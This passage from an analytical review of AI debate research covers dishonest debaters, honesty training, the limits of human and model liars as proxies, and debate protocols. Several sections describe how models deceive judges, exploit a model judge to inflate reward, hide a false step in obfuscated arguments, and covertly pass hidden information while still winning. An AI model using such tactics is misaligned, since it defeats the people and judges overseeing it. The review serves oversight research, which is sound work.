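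The trained debaters were still poor at rebuttal. In one published transcript about a family's reasons for travelling through space, both copies of the model begin their second speech by saying that the other's argument rests on "a misinterpretation" of a character's words. This fits the earlier observation that judges did as well after one speech per side as after two. A dishonest debater trained this way has rarely faced an opponent that could refute its argument.

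### When the model would choose the wrong answer itself

A debater defending the wrong answer may not be lying in any ordinary sense if it would have given that answer anyway. Arnesen and colleagues asked their imitation-only debater which answer it would prefer to defend, and it picked the correct one 66% of the time. Debate judges were right 82.5% of the time when the model preferred the correct answer and 65.7% when it preferred the wrong one, which gives deception rates of 17.5% and 34.3%. The gap in consultancy was similar, with judge accuracies of 73.5% and 56.7%.

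Arnesen and colleagues use the model's choice as a measure of difficulty, which is the main problem with reading these figures as an effect of belief. A question that misleads the debater probably offers better evidence for the wrong answer, so any debater, human or model, would find that answer easier to defend.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern on three tasks with a hidden article, including QuALITY. Across these tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help, except that Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better with debate than with no help. Every judge did best when it could read the article itself. To see what happens when a model can choose its side, the researchers reused the sessions in which the model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when answering the question directly with the article in view. The model chose correctly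 88% of the time.

In consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept the model's choice when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges were also deceived more often by these mistaken consultants than by consultants with wrong answers in general. In debate, judges followed the model's choice less often and caught far more of its mistakes, but they also rejected some correct choices. Kenton and colleagues again suspect that the questions on which a model errs are harder than average. Whatever the cause, a consultant that chose its wrong answer appears more likely to mislead the judge than one that has to defend an answer it would have rejected.

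Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate belief from truth by using questions with no correct answer. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, then again in different words, and treated a stable answer as the model's belief. All four models gave stable answers to 145 of the questions. The models then argued both sides of these, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

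Models were more persuasive in both debate and consultancy when they defended the side that matched their belief. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments written by the same model, it rated the arguments against that model's belief as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

The judge's own opinions may explain both results. The four debaters and the judge come from companies that train their models on similar text and towards similar values, so the judge will often share a debater's belief. A model defending a shared belief has an advantage even with a mediocre argument. Carro and colleagues told the judge to stay objective, but that doesn't remove its opinions. Only questions on which the debaters disagree can separate the effect of a model's belief from the effect of a view's general popularity.

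This task is very different from hidden-passage reading. It has no text to quote, no fact to conceal and no wrong answer, and its judge can have an opinion from the start. The study shows that being assigned to argue against its usual answer can make a debater less persuasive even when no answer is wrong. It can't show how much of a dishonest debater's disadvantage on QuALITY comes from this effect.

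### Whether training ends in exploiting the judge

In a short training run, Radhakrishnan's debater found a phrase that an untrained judge favored. A stronger model with more training might find something worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, tested this on competition mathematics. Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at the task, here by exploiting the judge's errors. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model judge supplies the reward.

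One model played both "Alice", who solved a problem, and "Bob", who criticised her solution. A weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The baseline removed Bob, so the judge saw only the solution, much as it would in consultancy. There was no hidden text, and nobody assigned Alice a wrong answer. She misled the judge when she got a problem wrong and defended her answer, and Bob misled it when he attacked a correct solution.

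Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. Adding Bob kept the judge reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge, so debate recovered 45% of the gap between the last two. The researchers consider the lasting stability more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because on real tasks no one would know when to stop training.

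Some of that stability may reflect slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so she had fewer chances to learn how to fool the judge in the same number of steps. Slower training is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak.

The stability also depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem. The model solved nearly two thirds of the problems at the start of training, and if it still did, most of Bob's wins were against correct solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that players trained with debate will probably end up exploiting the judge unless the designers restrict them. They also acknowledge that a word limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

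Kenton, Janzer and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained solvers and critics on mathematics. In that study accuracy rose, but critics increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that the study used an easier dataset, which its starting model had nearly mastered. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its private reasoning. But Bob's wins without a word limit suggest that critics can learn to exploit the judge on harder problems too.

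With an even weaker judge, reward hacking appeared sooner, but a rebuttal from Alice after Bob's critique compensated for this. On hidden-passage reading, extra rounds improved accuracy little, but those debaters had been trained only briefly or not at all. Rebuttals may become more valuable once a debater has learned to exploit the judge.

The mathematics results make the positive 2024 findings on hidden-passage debate look less secure. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model for two iterations, and the training may have stopped well before exploitation would begin. Verified quotes and a second debater who knows the text should make exploitation harder than in mathematics, but nobody has shown that they prevent it under long training.

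### When the judge stops checking

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied how a judge uses an opponent's criticism. A proposer model solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle and defended its solution. A critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic could take either side, so neither debater had to lie, and the judge could see the whole problem. The setup is therefore a better test of judging than of dishonest debating.

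The researchers measured accuracy by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points compared with a proposer who argued alone, and judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

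In the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often once a critic had joined, weighing the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairings, they can't separate this explanation from general differences in ability.

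In hidden-passage debates, the debaters can read the story and the judge can't, so the debaters always know more. The judge can check only whether a claim fits the verified quotes, not whether a debater has left out the passage that matters. If the judge treats two confident debaters as conflicting witnesses, the liar wins about half the time. An honest debater therefore has to supply evidence the judge can use, which the weaker models of 2023 and 2024 often failed to do.

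### What held back the model liar of 2023

Lack of skill is the best-supported explanation for GPT-4's poor performance in 2023. GPT-4 gave little new evidence and answered opponents badly, and judges often rejected its answers even when they were correct. Arnesen and colleagues showed that training on debates can reduce this general weakness, since their debater learned to quote more and won more often. Their consultants also became more convincing, by about the same amount whether their answer was correct or wrong. If a reluctance to lie had been the main obstacle, those defending wrong answers should have gained more.

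That comparison has a weakness, because the model had already imitated hundreds of dishonest speeches before self-play began. This may have removed a reluctance to argue dishonestly that GPT-4 still had. With best-of-n, which had no such imitation beforehand, dishonest consultants did gain more than honest ones. That result and the self-defeating behaviour of models on other tasks suggest that models are handicapped only when arguing for wrong answers, as we would expect from honesty training.

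The experiments on belief are also consistent with an effect of honesty training, but they have other possible explanations. Models defended wrong answers more successfully when they would have chosen those answers themselves, but this could be because those questions were harder, even if the models weren't reluctant to lie. All five debaters in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study had higher ratings when defending correct answers than wrong ones, which could also be because there is usually more evidence for the truth. Kenton and colleagues accept that honesty training may have hampered their dishonest debaters and suggest repeating the study with "helpful-only" models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to be honest.

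The evidence on prompting is mixed. GPT-4's prompt in 2023 already contained two complete human sessions, and the few-shot results with Claude 2.1 suggest that more examples would have added little. But private space for planning made debaters more persuasive in Khan and colleagues' prompt tests. Fleming's small replication found a benefit from debate without optimisation, but this is little evidence about the dishonest debater because a better honest debater would produce the same result.

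Prompts may matter less once training rewards a model for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues prompted their model to behave in a misaligned way, but training still raised its accuracy, both with and without a critic. A weak or contradictory prompt is therefore a bigger concern for the GPT-4 of 2023, which was not trained to debate, than for a trained debater.

None of these experiments compares the same model with and without honesty training, using the same prompt and judges. In consultancy, such a comparison could show whether honesty training or a lack of skill limits the model's deception. If removing the training raised the deception rate while judges believed correct answers as often as before, the training probably handicapped the model. If the deception rate hardly changed, the model probably lacked the skill to lie well.

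## Human or model: which liar is the better proxy for a future system

None of these experiments removed a model's honesty training, so the human debaters are the only liars on the hidden-passage task who we can be sure never had such training. Whether that makes them the better proxy depends on what we want to learn about a future system.

### The case for human liars

A person who has to defend a wrong answer in a debate game just tries to win. The human debaters of 2023 could also learn between sessions, unlike GPT-4.

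Michael and colleagues published notes from their feedback sessions that record some of what the participants learned. A dishonest consultant asked for evidence for the other answer can say that the story contains none. If the judge then wonders why that answer was listed at all, it can help to look cooperative and give the judge some of what they want. The notes also warn judges not to believe a consultant just because the consultant engages with them.

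The advice for judging GPT-4 was different. Judges could ask it about the other answer, and its response would often expose the lie. They could ask for a summary of the whole story, which might reveal the correct answer. They could also look for quotes that had little to do with the surrounding argument, because GPT-4 was bad at spin. According to the notes, asking human consultants for evidence for the other side might not work. A judge who had practised only on GPT-4 would therefore have learned habits that fail against a liar who is trying to win, the kind that people worry about in future systems.

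### The case against human liars

Human liars had little practice by the standards of machine learning. The 2023 study contains 154 human debates and about 48 dishonest human consultancies. That is roughly 200 attempts to lie, an average of about ten for each of the 19 participants. The 2024 tournament alone had about 23,000 debates, each with one dishonest debater.

With so few attempts, the students may have missed the best lies. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have overlooked dishonest strategies strong enough to defeat debate, or given up too easily. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, because a reader would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the honest debater would have rebutted it and whether the judge would have believed it.

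The two people in a debate also differed in skill. Random assignment balances this on average, but the average still includes sessions in which a strong liar met a weak opponent, and the argument for debate applies to equally capable debaters. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 11 of the 24 misjudged human debates (46%), so some of the human deception rate reflects weak opposition. They mention a similar complaint about courts, where the outcome can depend on which side has the better lawyer, and point out that AI debates can avoid this problem by using the same model on both sides.

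### The case for model liars

Self-play gives the honest debater and the liar the same ability, and researchers can raise or lower that ability while keeping the questions and the judge fixed. Khan and colleagues cite this control as an advantage over earlier studies with human debaters. Researchers can therefore measure how a judge's accuracy changes as liars improve, which matters more for future systems than the deception rate at any one skill level.

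Models are also more similar to the systems that debate is meant to supervise. A future dishonest system will probably have learned to argue by training against a judge, and it may pick up whatever habits that judge rewards. Model debaters already do this. One learned to open every false case with the same concession because its judge rewarded it. Students competing on a leaderboard are unlikely to develop the same faults.

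### The case against model liars

The main objection to using a model as the proxy is its honesty training. In self-play, the two copies of the model are equal in ability, but this training handicaps only the copy that has to lie. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their models tended to be honest and say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

Models' reluctance to lie also affects the honest side. Michael and colleagues warn against training debaters only from models that have already learned to be helpful and honest. Strong lies might then appear only once systems are much more capable, and honest debaters would have had no practice in answering them. So a test with reluctant liars can underestimate how strong lies can be and overestimate how well honest debaters refute them.

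The debaters were also lightly optimised, since best-of-n only selects among a model's usual arguments and the training runs on hidden-passage debate were short. They were models from 2023 and 2024, and their honest copies made basic mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater's poor use of evidence contributed to 67% of the errors in debates with human judges.

On balance, human liars are the better proxy for how a motivated liar behaves, especially when the judge is suspicious, while model liars are the better proxy for what happens as both sides become more skilled. Researchers run into problems when they use the difference between human and model liars to predict the effect of greater skill.

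### Does moving from GPT-4 to people show the effect of skill?

Michael and colleagues treat the switch from GPT-4 to human debaters as an increase in the debaters' capability. After the switch, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. The researchers take these results as evidence that more skilled debaters make debate work better and consultancy work worse.

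The trend itself is statistically weak. Debate beat consultancy by 10.5 percentage points with people and lost to it by 2.1 points with GPT-4, so the difference between the two gaps is 12.6 points. If the sessions were independent, its standard error would be

√(Σ p(1 − p)/n) ≈ 8.3 points

where the sum runs over the four conditions, p is the accuracy in each and n the number of sessions. If skill made no difference to the gap, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 13% of the time.

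The cause is also uncertain, because people and GPT-4 differ in honesty training, practice and instructions as well as skill. Honesty training alone could explain why accuracy in consultancy was lower with people, if it made GPT-4 a less convincing liar.

However, honesty training can't explain the rise in judges' accuracy in debate, because better lies against an equally good opponent should deceive judges more often. Nor can it explain why judges believed honest human consultants more often than an honest GPT-4. These results suggest that people were also better at finding and presenting evidence. The link to skill is therefore more plausible for debate than for consultancy, where training could account for much of the result.

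Michael and colleagues also support the inference with their analysis of errors. In 52% of the misjudged human consultancies (13 of 25), the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They expect this problem to get worse as consultants become more skilled, and they expect honest debaters to miss evidence less often. Both expectations are reasonable, but the analysis covers only sessions in which the judge was wrong, so it can't show how often the honest debater won because the liar had missed a good move. They accept that dishonest debaters would improve as well, and that only further experiments can show the net effect.

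### How far the 2024 results repair the inference

Khan and colleagues compared models with other models, so their comparison doesn't involve a switch from machine to human experts. They also found that as the experts became more persuasive, accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy. Their samples were much larger.

But the underlying model was the best predictor of persuasiveness, and models differ in training as well as skill. A cleaner test uses one model and varies only the number of drafts, so honesty training stays the same.

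On that test, the consultancy result holds up well with a model judge. Selection alone made dishonest consultants more convincing, and it helped them more than honest consultants. The debate result is less clear, because GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness levelled off after about 16 drafts, and accuracy with human judges showed no trend across the pilots as the number of drafts rose. The best evidence from a single model is the later self-play study, in which training one small model to win raised accuracy in debate by four points. The same study found no clear change in consultancy, so even the consultancy result may depend on how researchers improve the consultant.

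The 2024 results therefore make the inference from 2023 more credible but don't fully justify it. They are good evidence that more persuasive debaters don't make judges less accurate on this task, and somewhat weaker evidence that such debaters make judges more accurate. But they cover only a narrow range of models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4-Turbo, so the trend would not reflect a type of lie that only a far more capable system could construct.

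After publication, readers criticised the 2024 study for stating its result too broadly. The abstract claimed that debate consistently helps models and people answer questions, and one critic wanted it to specify that the result was for the QuALITY dataset, with debaters who know more than otherwise similar judges. The critic also wanted the main text to mention the failures on other tasks, which were in an appendix. One of the researchers agreed that hidden-passage debate is a narrow domain and promised to qualify the abstract, which now names QuALITY.

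Another reader objected that "Leads to More Truthful Answers" in the title sounds like a general law, and that people working on AI governance may read only the title. Changing "leads" to "led" would have fixed this. The first critic disagreed and thought a title could make a conceptual point that the paper supports only weakly, as long as the abstract was accurate. The past tense would still have suited the evidence better, since the later Google DeepMind study found a smaller effect of debater strength across nine tasks.

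### Are skilled people still the upper limit?

The 2023 design also assumed that skilled people argue better than models. That was true of GPT-4 on the hidden-passage task, but by 2026 it was no longer true in general, at least on questions of opinion.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which speakers argue for and against a motion. Each debate had six turns and was rated by five people who didn't know who the debaters were. The model was roughly level with its opponents, winning 51.2% of the debates and ranking sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and convincingness.

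Newer models did better than that in conversations without an opponent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several of them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or a model for about 14 minutes. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

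Practice didn't close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them chat with the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on people's views grew by only one point, which could be chance. Across the groups in the first two studies, none of 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the estimate for AI.

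The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Before these limits, the AI's replies had averaged 294 words and begun almost at once, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds.

Both hidden-passage experiments limited the length of each turn, which takes away much of the advantage that let the models beat elite debaters. Skilled people may therefore still be a fair benchmark for short arguments. But they no longer mark an upper limit, since a system that supervises or advises people will not usually have to keep its arguments to 750 characters.

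### Why open topics differ from checkable falsehoods

Someone who argues for a policy can usually build the case from true claims. A liar on the hidden-passage task has to work around passages that contradict the assigned answer, while an opponent who has read the same story looks for those passages. The AI's advantage in the policy conversations seems to come from producing many relevant facts quickly, and this helps less when most of the relevant facts support the other side.

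Honesty training also interferes less with arguing on open topics. A model can argue for either side of a policy question without saying anything it would classify as false, so its success there doesn't show that it would defend a wrong answer equally well. The measures also differ, because a shift of a few points on a 100-point scale may leave a person on the same side of the question, while deception on the hidden-passage task succeeds only if the judge chooses the wrong answer.

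A quiz experiment comes closer to the hidden-passage task. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. A partner tried over chat to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who was paid for succeeding. As in consultancy, nobody argued against the partner.

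| Share of questions on which people chose the partner's answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid participants |
|---|---|---|
| Partner argued for the correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Partner argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Difference | 42.9 points | 49.8 points |

Some people would have picked the wrong answer without any persuasion, so the second row overstates how often the partner deceived them. That can't explain why Claude did better than people, because the computer assigned partners at random. In the 2023 consultancies, the gap in the last row was larger for GPT-4 (61 points) than for people (48). In the quiz, the gap was smaller for Claude than for people, so Claude's lies were harder to tell from its honest arguments.

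So a model with honesty training can lie more successfully than a motivated person, at least in a short chat about a quiz question. Two differences limit how far this result applies to debate. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers without months of practice, and Claude's influence faded over repeated questions while theirs did not. Liu and colleagues connect this fading to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. People may still be better at adapting to a judge who has become suspicious.

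None of these three studies had skilled people and models defend falsehoods against an informed opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the most skilled people, but without an opponent. Belluzzo and colleagues included opponents, but their questions had no correct answers. Liu and colleagues used mostly questions of fact, but no expert persuaders. Until a study combines expert persuaders, informed opponents and questions with correct answers, it remains uncertain whether the strongest human debaters or the newest models would lie more successfully on the hidden-passage task.

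### A gap in reasoning

Human and model liars on this task are both limited as proxies for a future system, because they know more than the judge about only one text. A future system might instead reason better than its judge, who could then see all the evidence and still not follow the argument.

Khan and colleagues tried settings without hidden text before they chose QuALITY, and debate did not help. They tested GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten standard benchmarks, and on nine of the ten, accuracy was lower than the best result from prompting a single model. When GPT-4 debated and the weaker Claude 2 judged, Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. On very difficult science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case for either side.

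The researchers suspected that the weaker judge couldn't reason well enough to use the arguments, and recommended trying again with better models. The 2026 study of programming problems and puzzles partly supports this, since debate helped a weaker judge in three of five pairings. But those critics could choose which side to take, so the study is little evidence of how a judge would cope with a debater who reasons better and is determined to mislead.

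Some knowledge may also be impossible for any debater to put into a few quotes. In the 2023 human debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, and that was usually enough. Michael and colleagues point out that an expert's intuition, or a pattern learned from thousands of examples, may have no short justification. An honest debater with that kind of knowledge could be right and still have little evidence to show the judge.

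### Arguments whose flaw no one can find

The 2018 proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The hidden-passage task is an easy test of this assumption because one quote is often enough to refute a lie. In "The Cool War", the refutation relied mostly on the stolen invoice.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a harder case in 2020, when they had people debate simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Barnes called it the problem of obfuscated arguments. As Michael and colleagues describe it, a dishonest debater makes a long argument with many parts. Both debaters know the argument is wrong, but neither can confidently say which part contains the mistake.

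Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. If the honest debater has to guess which one, the judge will examine a sound step 99 times out of 100, and the liar's argument will look stronger because that step held up. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some correct answers have no short proof.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. Unlike in the physics debates, their debaters could support claims with quotes and their judges could ask questions. But we can infer little about obfuscation from a low deception rate under these conditions. Questions about a short story rarely need a long chain of reasoning, so neither the students nor GPT-4 had much opportunity to hide a mistake in one.

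The original mathematical argument for debate assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the false step. When both debaters are equally capable but limited, obfuscated arguments appear and are hard to avoid. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for that situation. A proponent splits a claim into smaller claims, and a challenger either disputes one further or shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proponent loses.

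Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the relevant papers support it. The proponent says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so the proponent has misdescribed at least one sixth of them. The challenger checks one paper at random from the alleged two thirds and catches a lie with probability of at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Now suppose the proponent says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One misdescribed paper is enough to overturn the majority, so a random check may succeed only once in 50 tries. Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the debaters split claims d times in a row, the challenger's chance of catching a lie is at least

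1/ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, each repetition has a 1/64 chance of exposing the lie, so about 290 repetitions would expose it with 99% probability. If each claim had 99 parts, a full check would cover about 970,000 parts.

The protocol stops obfuscation by ruling out fragile arguments, which also puts some honest debaters at a disadvantage. A proof in which all 99 steps must hold has a sensitivity of 99, so a proponent with a correct but fragile proof would lose unless a sturdier argument existed. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. A capable liar could therefore be safe in practice, even from an equally capable opponent, when a claim has only fragile arguments. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 experiment shows how common such claims are outside short stories.

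### Winning honestly while misleading the judge

Deception rates also don't measure influence that leaves the verdict correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater that argues for the truth and wins, but selects, frames and orders its true claims to serve another aim. It can pursue that aim freely as long as its chance of winning stays above some threshold.

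Their worked example is a debater that uses the debate to convey information about something the judge never asked about. They measure this as

I(Q; V | X)

which is the number of bits that the judge's view of the debate, V, reveals about a hidden variable Q beyond what the question X already reveals. In the protocol they analyse, a debater reports a probability at every step, and the rules have to tolerate small errors. A debater can tilt each report slightly without losing, and the information it conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check for errors that persist over several rounds, which limits this strategy but doesn't guarantee that nothing gets through.

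This result is mathematical and does not show that any model behaves this way. Still, hidden-passage debates leave debaters the same kind of freedom. An honest debater in "The Cool War" could win with the stolen invoice and choose the other quotes to give the judge a false impression of Colonel James, Pashkov's American rival. The judge would still pick the correct answer, so the session would count as a success.
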